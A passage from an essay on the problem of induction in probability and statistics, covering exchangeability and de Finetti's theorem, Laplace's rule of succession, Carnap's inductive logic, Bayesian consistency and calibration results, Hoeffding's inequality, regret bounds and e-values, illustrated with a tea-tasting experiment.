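| Uniform prior over θ | 5 right out of 5 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 6 to 1 | 6/7 |
| Five red and five white balls | 3 red out of 3 | 5/210 | 50/210 | 2 to 5 | 2/7 |

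The data supply r and s, but A and B come from the prior. Exchangeability alone does not determine whether a run of successes should raise or lower our expectation of another success.

### De Finetti's representation theorem

The urn runs out after ten draws. De Finetti's best-known result, from 1931, concerns sequences that could go on for ever. If a person judges every finite stretch of such a sequence exchangeable, then:

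- they must be certain that the proportion of successes will settle down to some limit θ;
- their probability for any particular sequence with k successes in n trials is the average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, weighted by their credences about θ, and only one set of weights fits.

The converse also holds, since any such average is exchangeable. A person who judges the order irrelevant therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who assumes the trials are independent with a constant but unknown chance and puts a prior on that chance.

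Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, shows that any finite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to drawing all the balls, without replacement, from an urn picked at random from a collection with different contents. A few draws hardly change the contents of a large urn. If an urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, and the first three drawn are red, the probability that the next is red is 497/997, or about 0.498. As the number of balls grows, drawing without replacement approaches independent trials with a constant chance.

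In an infinite exchangeable sequence, a success never lowers the probability of another, because the probability of two successes is the average of θ², which is at least the square of the average of θ. With the ten-ball urn, two reds have a probability of 2/9, which is less than the square of 1/2, so those credences cannot be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence. In the infinite case, a success raises the probability of another unless the person is already certain of θ. An experimenter who finds all sequences equally probable is certain that θ is 1/2, so a success doesn't change their probability of another.

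De Finetti believed that probability is only credence, and he used the theorem to argue that statisticians could talk about the order of outcomes instead of unknown chances. Romeijn prefers to use the theorem in the opposite direction. He thinks statistical hypotheses are worth keeping because they are often the easiest way to specify a set of predictions, and because they make the assumptions behind those predictions explicit.

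However we use the theorem, the inductive assumption is the judgment that the whole sequence is exchangeable, which treats the cups not yet poured as interchangeable with the five already tasted. Under the rival to the skill hypothesis, the student's chance of being right is 3/4 for the first five cups and 1/2 for every cup after that. A mistake followed by five right answers is then only a third as probable as five right answers followed by a mistake. So anyone who gives this rival some credence, and divides the rest among constant chances, does not judge the cups exchangeable. Neither does someone who suspects that the student is learning as she goes, since they will expect her mistakes to come early.

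Zabell credits the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson with seeing, in 1924, that a judgement of this kind could replace vague principles such as the uniformity of nature. The judgement is more precise than those principles, but it still needs a source.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Under the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, if r of n trials have succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The rule follows from a uniform prior on the probability of success, and we can derive it without calculus.

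1. Mark a point at random on a line from 0 to 1 and let its position be θ. This gives θ a uniform prior.
2. For each cup, mark another point at random. Count the answer as right if the point falls to the left of θ, which happens with probability θ.
3. After n cups there are n + 1 points on the line, with n + 2 gaps between and around them. If we know only the order of the points, the next one is equally likely to fall in any gap.
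4. If r answers were right, r points lie to the left of θ, and so do r + 1 of the gaps.
5. The probability that the next answer is right is therefore (r + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds would be far greater for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

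According to Howson (1997), in *A Logic of Induction*, this result was so striking because it seemed to refute Hume by proving that we can reason from past to future assuming only "an evenly distributed ignorance". But ignorance could equally well be spread evenly over θ², which changes the student's probability of getting her first cup right from 1/2 to 2/3.

The philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that the rule also holds for a finite urn of any size if every possible composition is equally probable. Suppose an urn contains ten balls, and we give each of the 11 possible numbers of reds the same probability. After three reds, the probability of another is 4/5. Someone who knows that the urn began with five reds gets 2/7 from the same three draws. The difference comes entirely from their initial credences about the contents.

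The uniform prior also has a consequence that many people found unacceptable. If the first n trials are all successes, the probability that the first N will all be successes is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After five right answers, the probability that the student gets the first hundred cups right is only 6%. The probability that the sun will always rise is zero, and Zabell calculates that Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises give a probability of 0.56 that it will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

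This happens because the uniform prior gives zero probability to θ being exactly 1, and a prior of zero stays at zero. In 1919 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving some credence to the extreme values from the start. If an experimenter has a credence of 10% that the student never makes a mistake, and spreads the remaining 90% evenly, five right answers raise the 10% to 40%. This removes the problem, but it requires a different prior.

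### Carnap's inductive logic

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped that logic could determine the prior. In *Inductive Logic and Science* (1953), he argued that a statement such as "the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/5, given this evidence" is purely logical, so nobody can test it by waiting to see whether it rains. It describes a relation between the evidence and the hypothesis, which he called "partial deducibility". He defended a cautious version of the principle of indifference on the same grounds. He thought that to call two possibilities equally probable on some evidence is only to say that the evidence is symmetrical between them, so the principle does not derive facts from ignorance.

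Carnap imposed two symmetries on the probabilities of observations. Each kind of outcome has the same initial probability, and the order of outcomes does not matter. His best-known system gives the next outcome a probability of

(m + λ/k)/(n + λ),

where m is the number of times that kind of outcome has occurred in n trials, k is the number of kinds, and λ is a positive number. We can think of λ as a number of imaginary earlier trials, divided equally among the kinds.

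| λ | Probability of a sixth right answer after five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.52 |

The symmetries alone do not imply that each success raises the probability of another. An experimenter who gives every sequence the same probability respects both symmetries but never learns anything. Romeijn credits Carnap with deriving the result from the symmetries alone and regards this as a great success, which would answer Hume if the symmetries were logical. But Carnap's formula requires further assumptions, and even then λ is a free choice. By de Finetti's theorem, choosing a value of λ is equivalent to choosing a prior over θ.

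The predictions also depend on how we classify the outcomes. Suppose we have seen five pears, all green. If we set λ equal to the number of kinds, as in Johnson's extension of Laplace's rule, the probability that the next pear is green is 6/7 if we count the colours as green and not green, but 6/8 if we count them as green, red and yellow. Logic does not determine how many colours there are. Zabell concludes that Carnap's choice of language, and the assumption that its categories are equally probable, remain partly subjective.

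A more basic doubt is whether these relations exist. In the 1920s Ramsey dismissed similar proposals by the economist John Maynard Keynes, remarking that there "really do not seem to be any such things". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved between Carnap's followers, who count the extra constraints as logic, and de Finetti's, who count only the probability axioms. I find de Finetti's side more convincing, because two people with different values of λ will bet differently on the next cup without either contradicting themselves.

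### Howson's "Hume's theorem"

Howson (2013), in *Hume's theorem*, rejects the view of some Bayesians that de Finetti answered Hume's argument against induction. Anyone who judges the trials exchangeable and is not already certain of θ must become more confident of success after seeing successes, which looks like a probabilistic justification of induction. Howson argues that the probability calculus instead "fully endorses Hume's argument", using an elementary consequence of the calculus that he names after Hume.

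Howson's conclusion fits well with the fact that, under Bayes' theorem, data cannot change the ratio of credences in two hypotheses that give the data the same probability. The skill hypothesis and its rival, under which her chance drops to 1/2 after the fifth cup, give the first five results the same probability. Someone who thinks the two equally probable beforehand will still think so afterwards, and will give her a probability of 5/8 on the sixth cup. Depending on the initial credences, the prediction can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4, and the five cups do not narrow this range.

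In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) adapt Karl Popper's example of observing swans, here only in Raleigh, North Carolina. However many white swans we see there, we gain no reason to prefer "all swans are white" to "all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white". They report that Popper called a result of this kind "shattering".

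Nobody seriously expects the student's palate to change after the fifth cup, and that is a good reason for an experimenter to judge the cups exchangeable. But it relies on what we already believe about palates, and Hume would ask how we came to believe it. De Finetti's theorem shows what follows from the judgement of exchangeability, but gives no support for the judgement itself.

In 1983, Popper and David Miller tried to prove the stronger claim that evidence never gives inductive support. Let x be "she gets the first five right" and h be "she gets the sixth right". They argued that the part of h that goes beyond x is the claim "h, or not x", and proved that learning x can never raise the probability of this claim. On the uniform prior, it falls from 41/42 to 6/7. The calculation is correct, but their interpretation is doubtful. Before the tasting, the claim was probable mostly because she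 was unlikely to get all five right. Learning that she did rules out that way for the claim to be true, but gives no reason to expect a mistake on the sixth cup. Several philosophers rejected the argument soon after it appeared.

### Is conditionalisation the answer to Hume?

Howson thought Bayesians had a limited answer to Hume. He saw probability as a logic of consistency that leaves the premises open, which suggests that an inductive inference can be sound even if nobody has justified its premises. De Canson (2025) reconstructs this answer in four steps in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*.

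1. The problem of induction concerns how we should reason, and not which beliefs about unobserved cases are justified.
2. Sound inductive reasoning, like deduction, draws out only what is already in its premises.
3. The premises are a person's priors, which need no justification. People have to start from the beliefs they actually have, as the American philosopher Charles Peirce insisted.
4. The rule that leads from these premises to the conclusion is conditionalisation.

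The usual objection is that the posterior is only as good as the prior. Ramsey made it, and Samir Okasha and Marc Lange have repeated it more recently. De Canson thinks that it misses its target, because Howson never promised to justify anyone's posterior. The paper's own objection is that steps 3 and 4 are incompatible:

1. If conditionalisation is a rule of inference, people with particular priors ought to adopt particular posteriors. A weaker requirement, that people ought not to combine those priors with any other posteriors, is not enough, because they could satisfy it by abandoning the priors.
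2. To conditionalise is to change one's credences as little as the evidence allows.
3. It makes no sense to say that people ought to stay as close as possible to their priors if those priors have no authority.
4. So nobody can justify conditionalisation as a rule of inference without justifying the priors.
5. Howson's answer requires a justification of the rule without one of the priors, so it fails on its own terms.

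On the strong reading of the rule, an experimenter who thinks that mistakes become due ought to give the student a probability of 1/7 of getting the sixth cup right. That is hard to believe. More plausibly, the experimenter should either predict 1/7 or give up their strange prior, and giving up the prior would be wiser.

Howson's defenders might therefore reject the first premise and accept only the weaker requirement. In deductive logic too, someone who dislikes a conclusion can always give up a premise. The Dutch book argument for conditionalisation also supports only the weaker requirement, as de Canson acknowledges. This seems the best reply, but it would leave Howson without a rule for learning from experience, because the weaker requirement rules out some combinations of prior and posterior without favouring any particular prediction.

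The third premise can also be challenged. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that only changes of belief need justification, so people may rely on their priors until they have a reason to drop them. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalising maximises the expected accuracy of a person's credences, judged by that person's own prior. De Canson replies that this proof gives the posterior only whatever authority the prior had. I think this is right, since the proof applies equally to the experimenter who thinks that mistakes become due.

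According to De Canson, Bayesians can either look for a justification of the priors, which the axioms do not provide, or keep Howson's focus on reasoning and give up conditionalisation as the logic of induction. Ramsey took something like the second course, recommending that habits of inference be judged by whether the beliefs they produce are mostly true.

### A rule of succession without a prior

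Martin and colleagues try to avoid the dispute about priors by not using a prior. Like Neyman and Fisher, they start with the probability of the data under each value of θ. They measure how well a value fits a result by dividing the result's probability under that value by its highest probability under any value. The "possibility" of a value is then the probability, if that value is true, of a result that fits it no better than the actual result does.

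For five right answers out of five, this definition gives a possibility of about 6% to θ = 1/2, 25% to θ = 3/4, 67% to θ = 0.9, and 100% to any θ above about 0.92. Possibilities do not add up as credences do. The possibility of a range of θ is the highest possibility of any value in it, so "θ is at most 1/2" also has a possibility of 6%. The method guarantees an error rate of at most 5% in the sense that, whatever the true θ is, the probability that it receives a possibility of 5% or less is at most 5%.

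To get a prediction, Martin and colleagues choose the estimate of θ that minimises the expected squared error in the worst case that the possibilities allow. When every trial is a success, their estimate is below 1 and generally lies between Laplace's and the one from a prior that Jeffreys recommended. For five cups, that places it between 0.86 and 0.92. They count it as an advantage that nobody has to choose between these two priors, both of which are supposed to express ignorance. But their method also involves choices, such as using squared error to measure loss, and they note that one could rank the results differently.

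They keep the model's other assumptions, that there is a fixed number of independent trials with the same unknown chance of success and that the next trial has that chance too. They say that their conclusions have meaning only within the model, and they leave comparing the model with reality to a separate step. If the student's chance dropped to 1/2 after the fifth cup, their method would still give her a probability of at least 0.86 of getting the sixth cup right.

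## Guarantees for the long run and guarantees with weaker assumptions

Priors matter less as data accumulate. Two experimenters whose credences in skill start at 1/3 and 1/100 disagree widely after five right answers, with posteriors of 0.79 and 0.07. But if the student tastes a hundred cups in all and gets 75 right, the likelihood ratio of skill to guessing is about 480,000 to 1, and both experimenters are more than 99.9% sure of skill. Some Bayesians have used results like this to answer the charge that their premises are arbitrary, arguing that it hardly matters where people start if they all end up at the truth.

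### Doob's theorem

A procedure is consistent if its output converges on the truth as data accumulate. A Bayesian posterior is consistent at a parameter value θ₀ if, when θ₀ is the true value, credence in every interval around θ₀, however narrow, approaches 1 with chance 1. The definition doesn't require convergence on every possible sequence, because a student who is guessing could in principle get three cups in four right forever.

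Joseph Doob published the most general theorem on the subject in 1949, with little more than an outline of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a detailed proof. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent with the same distribution, given θ, and that different values of θ give different distributions. Under these assumptions, the posterior is consistent at every value of θ in a set with prior probability 1. For the tea experiment, the proof runs roughly as follows.

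1. Before each cup, the experimenter's expected next credence in a hypothesis, such as "θ is between 0.7 and 0.8", equals the present credence. A quantity that behaves like this and stays between 0 and 1 must settle down to a limit, with probability 1.
2. The limit is the credence that the experimenter would have after seeing the whole infinite sequence of answers.
3. The whole sequence reveals θ, because the proportion of right answers settles at θ.
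4. So the limit is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, with probability 1.

The probability in these steps comes from the experimenter's own prior and model. An experimenter who is certain that the student is guessing satisfies the theorem by giving probability 1 to converging on the truth, but will go on believing that θ is 1/2 whatever the student answers. Miller grants this but thinks it a poor reason to dismiss the theorem, because a prior spread over the whole range of θ does much better. In a model with finitely many parameters, such a prior can fail only on a set of values with zero total length, area or volume. The theorem does not establish whether any particular value belongs to that set.

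A sharper result holds when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with right and wrong answers. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, report that the posterior is then consistent at exactly the values in the prior's support, which are the values whose every neighbourhood has positive prior probability. An experimenter who spreads credence evenly from 1/2 to 1 will therefore learn the ability of any student who does at least as well as chance. If the student has the two tastes the wrong way round and is right one time in four, this experimenter's credence will concentrate just above 1/2.

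*On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) proves a theorem that holds for every sequence of observations. If several people all give some minimum credence to every reasonable region of the parameter space, their posteriors all concentrate near the observed proportions. But to connect these proportions to the student's chance, the model still has to assume that the cups are independent and her chance is constant.

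None of these results specifies how long convergence takes. If a student has a 3/4 chance of identifying each cup correctly, each cup multiplies the odds on skill by about 1.14 on average, so someone who starts with a credence of one in a trillion needs about 210 cups to reach even odds. More cups also don't help to distinguish two hypotheses that give every score the same probability, such as taste and sight of the colour.

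### Priors that cover the truth and still miss it

When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, it is no longer enough for the prior's support to contain the truth. Suppose the student comes back every day, and the experimenter counts the cups up to and including her first mistake. The count can be any positive whole number. An experimenter who assumes that the days are independent and alike, but not that the student's chance of a mistake is the same on every cup, has to spread credence over all probability distributions on the positive whole numbers.

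In 1963 the statistician David Freedman constructed a prior for this kind of problem that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but whose posterior concentrates on a different distribution. Both distributions have the form that a constant chance would produce, so the student could have one constant chance while the experimenter became ever more certain of another.

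This can happen because two distributions count as neighbours if they give similar probabilities to, say, the first fifty counts, even if they differ greatly about rare outcomes. In a long enough series, rare outcomes keep occurring, and the likelihood of a hypothesis that makes them far too improbable keeps falling relative to that of the truth. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found a stricter condition that rules this out. It measures distance by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and a hypothesis, which is 0.13 per cup when the truth is skill and the hypothesis is guessing. The posterior converges if the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses within every distance of the truth, however small. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, published in 2016, concludes that Doob's theorem may satisfy a Bayesian, but a frequentist demands strictly more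 and so has fewer priors to choose from.

Some priors are consistent at every distribution on the whole numbers. One way to construct them is to break up a stick of length 1. The first piece is the probability of the first outcome, a random share of what remains is the probability of the second, and so on. Diaconis and Freedman note that an experimenter can express almost any opinion about the first thousand outcomes and leave the rest to stick-breaking. This solves the problem well, but coherence does not require anyone to use such a prior.

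One reaction to Freedman's priors was, "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." In 1986 he and Persi Diaconis answered with an example built from priors that practising Bayesians had recommended. Suppose the clinic wants to estimate a patient's true blood sugar without assuming that its errors are normal. It assumes only that they are symmetric around zero, puts a normal prior on the true level, and centres its prior for the shape of the errors on the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate does not converge. After many readings, it is close to some distance γ above the true level about half the time, and close to γ below it the other half.

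The calculation treats the errors as Cauchy-distributed, so it favours the value θ that minimises the average of log(1 + (x − θ)²) over the readings x. When the error distribution has three peaks, that value can lie to either side of the centre, depending on chance variation in the data. The plain average of the readings and the median would both have converged on the true level. The Bayesian estimate also converges if the error distribution has one peak and falls away steadily on both sides, so the clinic would still have to know something about the distribution's shape.

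*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives a more recent example, a mistake Linero came across while reviewing another analyst's work. The analyst starts with a guess H at the distribution of the data and a number α that sets how many imaginary observations the guess counts as, much like Carnap's λ. The resulting prior, a Dirichlet process, can come arbitrarily close to any distribution. The analyst wants to "express ignorance" about the weight of the guess, and so puts a prior on α as well so that the data determine the weight.

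| Prior on α | Where the posterior ends up |
|---|---|
| Half-normal (very thin tail) | The true distribution |
| Exponential with mean 1 | About 68% the true distribution and 32% the guess |
| Half-Cauchy (heavy tail) | The guess |

Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process produces repeated values, but continuous measurements never repeat exactly. In this model, the absence of repeats is evidence that α is large, and a large α gives more weight to the guess. With the half-Cauchy prior, an infinite amount of data leads the analyst back to the guess, however wrong it was. Linero advises choosing α by testing predictions on held-out data, a step that doesn't use Bayes' theorem. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) also departs from Bayes' theorem, replacing the usual posterior with one designed to converge whatever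 the prior. Both remedies address bad priors rather than false models. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives conditions under which the posterior still converges when every hypothesis is wrong.

### Confidence in one's own forecasts

Philip Dawid's 1982 theorem on the calibration of Bayesian forecasters assumes neither a parameter nor independent observations. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, explains it for a forecaster who gives a probability of snow each day. A critic uses a computable rule to pick out some of the days, based only on the past weather and the forecast for the day in question. The forecaster is calibrated on those days if the average difference between the outcome (1 for snow, 0 for none) and the forecast tends to zero. Dawid proved that anyone who forecasts by conditionalising a prior must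 give probability 1 to being calibrated for all such rules at once.

It is easy to find a sequence of answers for which the certainty is misplaced. Suppose an experimenter uses Laplace's rule to forecast the student's answers, which alternate wrong, right, wrong, right indefinitely. The successive forecasts of a right answer are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7. The student is wrong whenever the forecast is 1/2 and right whenever it is lower. The student's overall success rate matches the forecasts well enough, but a critic who checks the high and low forecasts separately will find both badly wrong. The experimenter's prior gives this sequence probability zero, and she never adjusts to the pattern because that prior treats the order of the answers as irrelevant.

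David Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that for every forecasting system there are sequences on which it is not calibrated. One example is the sequence in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. Belot adds that such failures are in one sense the normal case, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting infinite record, and the second wants to prevent this. The second player can always win by contradicting the forecasts at every turn for long enough to ruin the averages. Mathematicians call a set of sequences meagre if the second player can always keep the record out of it, and call its complement typical.

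Belot's companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), turns this into a charge of immodesty ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose the experimenter wonders whether the student will eventually stop making mistakes permanently. No finite record can settle this, so an open-minded experimenter should always be open to persuasion either way. An opponent can defeat such an experimenter as follows.

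1. Show right answers until the experimenter's credence that she has stopped making mistakes is at least 1/2.
2. Show further answers, including mistakes, that bring the credence below 1/2.
3. Repeat both steps for ever.

The resulting sequence contains infinitely many mistakes, so the hypothesis is false, but the credence never settles. For an open-minded prior, sequences that keep the credence from settling are typical in the sense of the game. Belot objects that Bayesians must give this failure probability zero, even if they can see how easily it might happen. In Belot's view, this requirement forbids "a reasonable epistemological modesty". Belot does not blame Bayesians for the failure itself, since any open-minded method has the same problem.

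### Replies to Belot

One reply is that typicality in this sense has little to do with what anyone should believe. If a coin is fair, the proportion of heads converges to 1/2 with probability 1, yet the set of sequences with this property is meagre. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, use this example to argue against a rule that nobody should be certain of a meagre set, since the rule would forbid believing that a coin is fair. They think Belot needs only the weaker premise that it is sometimes permissible to give a typical kind of failure positive probability. The usual Bayesian theory still forbids that.

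Bayesians can allow it by giving up countable additivity. Under this axiom, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. De Finetti rejected the axiom as a requirement because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number. Every ticket would have probability zero, and the zeros do not add up to one. The abstract of *Bayesian humility* (Elga 2015) concludes that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who agree with de Finetti.

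Suppose two experimenters both think that all sequences of answers of any given length are equally probable. The first accepts countable additivity, and is therefore certain that the proportion of right answers will settle at 1/2. Nielsen and Stewart show that the second can drop the axiom and consistently give this outcome probability zero. (De Finetti's conclusion that the proportion must settle at some limit relies on the axiom too.) The two assign the same probabilities to the results of any finite number of cups, so no tasting could show which of them is right. The certainty in Doob's theorem thus depends partly on countable additivity, which no data can test.

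We still don't know which guarantees hold without the axiom of countable additivity. In 2021 Michael Nielsen published what seemed to be an exact condition for a strong kind of convergence, in which one can exclude a set of sequences of small probability and then name, for any desired accuracy, a number of observations that is enough for all the others. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, construct a counterexample that meets Nielsen's condition and whose posteriors converge with probability 1, but not in this strong way. They also show that some probabilities that violate the axiom converge strongly, so a Bayesian who drops it does not necessarily lose the guarantee.

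Another reply is that the problem arises only for questions about infinite sequences. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears for someone learning from a large but finite number of observations. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, proves a related result. If the prior gives every finite record positive probability, and the question concerns a quantity that finite records can approximate ever more closely, credences converge to the truth along every sequence. This covers whether the student will get at least eight of the next ten cups right, but not whether she will eventually stop making mistakes for good.

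Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025) shows that, for people whose credences a computer could calculate, convergence is guaranteed on exactly the algorithmically random sequences. Roughly, these are the sequences with no computable pattern to which the person's prior gives probability zero. This describes where convergence can fail much better than "a set of probability zero" does. But the prior determines which sequences count as random, so the guarantee still depends on the Bayesian's own prior.

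Belot's objection therefore seems right about the theory but unimportant for the tea experiment. The experimenter wants to know about the next cup, or the next hundred, and convergence theorems give no information about either. The experimenter needs bounds that hold at a given sample size.

### Bounds for any shape of distribution

In 1963 Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that needs neither a prior nor a bell curve. Let X̄ be the average of n independent quantities, each between 0 and 1, and let μ be its expected value. Then for any margin t,

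P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The proof has four steps.

1. If a quantity is never negative and has expected value m, the probability that it reaches k is at most m/k. Apply this to e^(sn(X̄ − μ)), where s is any positive number. The probability that X̄ exceeds μ by t or more is at most e^(−snt) times the expected value of that quantity.
2. Because the observations are independent, this expected value is the product of n separate ones.
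3. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the corresponding factor is at most e^(s²/8), whatever the shape of its distribution.
4. The bound is therefore e^(−snt + ns²/8). It is smallest when s = 4t, which gives e^(−2nt²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction and doubles the bound.

Setting Hoeffding's bound, 2e^(−2n × 0.0009), equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 40/0.0018, so 2,050 observations are needed to be 95% sure of an error of at most 0.03. The usual normal approximation for a proportion gives 1.96² × 0.25/0.03², or about 1,067. Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly twice as many at every margin of error because it has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1 and at every sample size.

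The inequality can be too weak to be useful in small samples. After five right answers out of five, a one-sided version puts the student's chance of a right answer above 0.45 with 95% confidence, which does not exclude guessing. The exact calculation for right and wrong answers gave a lower bound of 0.55.

Hoeffding's inequality does not require the student's chance to be constant. If it varies from cup to cup, the bound applies to the average of her chances over the cups she has tasted. After 2,050 cups the experimenter may know that average to within 0.03, but the student's chance on cup 2,051 could still be anything. To learn about that cup, the experimenter must again assume that it resembles the others.

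Independence is also essential. Suppose the student guesses on the first cup, and some flaw in the pouring makes every later answer right if the first was right and wrong if it was wrong. Her expected proportion of correct answers is 1/2, but the observed proportion will be 0 or 1, and the experimenter learns no more from 2,050 cups than from one.

Statisticians call such methods distribution-free because they make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They still assume that the data are independent, or at least exchangeable. Suppose the clinic has measured 39 patients and is about to measure another. If the 40 measurements are exchangeable and no two are equal, the last is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It therefore falls outside the range of the first 39 with probability 2/40, or 5%. If the clinic changes its instrument before the fortieth patient,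 the 5% no longer follows. A widely used method called conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to the errors of a forecasting formula, however bad the formula is.

### Why the range must be limited

Hoeffding's premise that the quantities lie between 0 and 1 cannot simply be dropped. R. R. Bahadur and L. J. Savage proved in 1956 that no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution with a finite mean.

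If we alter any distribution by replacing one observation in 100,000, on average, with ten billion, its mean rises by roughly 100,000. In a sample of 1,000 observations, the extreme value is absent 99% of the time, and the two distributions then produce the same data. A procedure that covers the new mean with probability 95% must therefore include it at least 94% of the time even when the data come from the original distribution. We can choose any extreme value and make it as rare as we like, so the procedure must include every number with probability at least 95%, and its intervals are usually infinitely long.

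By the same construction, any test of a hypothesis about the mean that has a 5% significance level for all these distributions has at most 5% power against any of them. More data do not help, because for every sample size there is an extreme value rare enough that the sample will probably not include it.

This is no problem for the student's answers, because a proportion always lies between 0 and 1, but it matters a great deal for insurance losses or flood damage. Someone who reports an interval for the average loss must have assumed a maximum loss, a limit on the variance or something similar, and even a thousand years of data without an extreme loss cannot establish that assumption.

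### Guarantees for every sequence

Some bounds on regret require no assumption about how the data arise. Regret is the difference between a forecaster's total penalty and that of the best rival on a fixed list. A simple bound of this kind follows from Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the penalty for each forecast is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The total penalty is then −ln of the probability given to the whole sequence. An experimenter with a prior of 1/3 for skill gives each sequence a probability that is the sum of two terms, one of which is 1/3 of the probability under the skill hypothesis. The experimenter's total penalty therefore exceeds that of someone who always forecasts 3/4 by at most ln 3, or about 1.10. After five right answers, the totals are 2.30 and 1.44. The same bound holds after a million cups, when it is negligible per cup. It holds whether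 the answers come from a student, a machine or an opponent trying to make the forecasts fail.

Similar bounds hold for other penalties. With squared error, for example, the total penalty of a suitable weighted average of N rival forecasts exceeds the best rival's by at most √((T ln N)/2) after T rounds. For ten rivals and 1,000 cups, this bound is about 34, or 0.034 per cup.

These proofs don't assume that nature is uniform, but their conclusions are correspondingly modest. A regret bound compares penalties already incurred, so if every rival on the list has forecast badly, the experimenter may have done so too. On the sequence that alternates between wrong and right, the experimenter does almost as well as someone who always forecasts 1/2, which takes no skill.

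A good record also doesn't guarantee a good next forecast. Suppose the student gets 750 of the first 1,000 cups right, then loses her sense of taste and is right half the time. By then the odds on skill are so high that they take about 900 more cups to become even, and for most of those cups the forecast stays close to 3/4. The regret bound holds throughout, because always forecasting 3/4 still has the best total record. An experimenter who relies on that record for the next cup is assuming that what has worked will continue to work, and Hume's argument applies to that assumption too.

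### Stopping at any time

Tests usually require the experimenter to fix the number of cups in advance. E-values, which statisticians have studied intensively since about 2019, remove that requirement. An e-value against a hypothesis is a nonnegative number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

We can think of it as the result of betting against the hypothesis. The experimenter starts with $1 and bets half of the current amount on each cup at even odds, so a right answer multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. If the student is guessing, the average factor is 1, so the expected profit is zero. After five right answers the experimenter has $7.59, which is also the likelihood ratio of skill to guessing.

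If the student is guessing, the probability that this fortune ever reaches $20, over an unlimited number of cups, is at most 1/20. Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. The experimenter can therefore look at the total after every cup, stop for any reason, and reject the hypothesis that the student is guessing if the total has reached $20, with an error rate of at most 5%. An ordinary test repeated after every cup does not have this guarantee. E-values from successive experiments can also be multiplied, even if the second experiment was run only because the first looked promising.

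This freedom requires more right answers, since it takes eight in a row to reach $20, whereas the test with exactly five cups rejects after five. The choice of bet also affects the result. If the student's chance of being right is 0.6, staking half the fortune each time loses money in the long run, although the guarantee on the error rate still holds.

The method extends to any measurement x between 0 and 1. To test the hypothesis that the mean is m, we multiply the fortune by 1 + λ(x − m) after each observation, with a stake λ chosen beforehand and small enough to keep the fortune from going negative. The values of m for which the fortune has never reached $20 form a 95% confidence set, and the 95% guarantee holds for all sample sizes at once. The proof assumes only that the expected value of each observation, given all the earlier ones, is m, so the observations need not be independent.

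That condition is weaker than the assumptions in Neyman's interval for blood sugar, but it is still an inductive assumption, and the data may violate it. For the tea test, it requires that a guesser's chance on each cup be 1/2, whatever happened on earlier cups. If the student can see the colour of the tea, the fortune will grow without limit even if she cannot taste any difference.

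## What follows when the model is false, and how models are checked

The clinic's 95% coverage follows from a theorem only if its readings come from the assumed model. If they do not, the theorem remains true, but nothing follows from it about this clinic. Its intervals might happen to contain the true level 95% of the time, or more often, or much less often. To find out which, we need other assumptions about how the readings arise.

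### Readings that are not independent

Suppose the errors of the clinic's analyser follow a first-order autoregressive process, in which each error is half the previous one plus a fresh random disturbance. Successive readings then have a correlation of 0.5, readings two apart have a correlation of 0.25, and the correlation halves again with each further step. Each reading is still normally distributed around the patient's true level μ with standard deviation σ, as the clinic assumes, so only the assumption of independence is false. The coverage of the clinic's interval can be calculated in five steps.

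1. The variance of a sum of n readings is the sum of their variances plus twice the covariances of all the pairs. For independent readings the covariances are zero, so the average X̄ has variance σ²/n.
2. Here the covariances of one reading with all the later ones add up to about σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = σ². Twice that for each of n readings gives 2nσ², on top of the nσ² from the variances.
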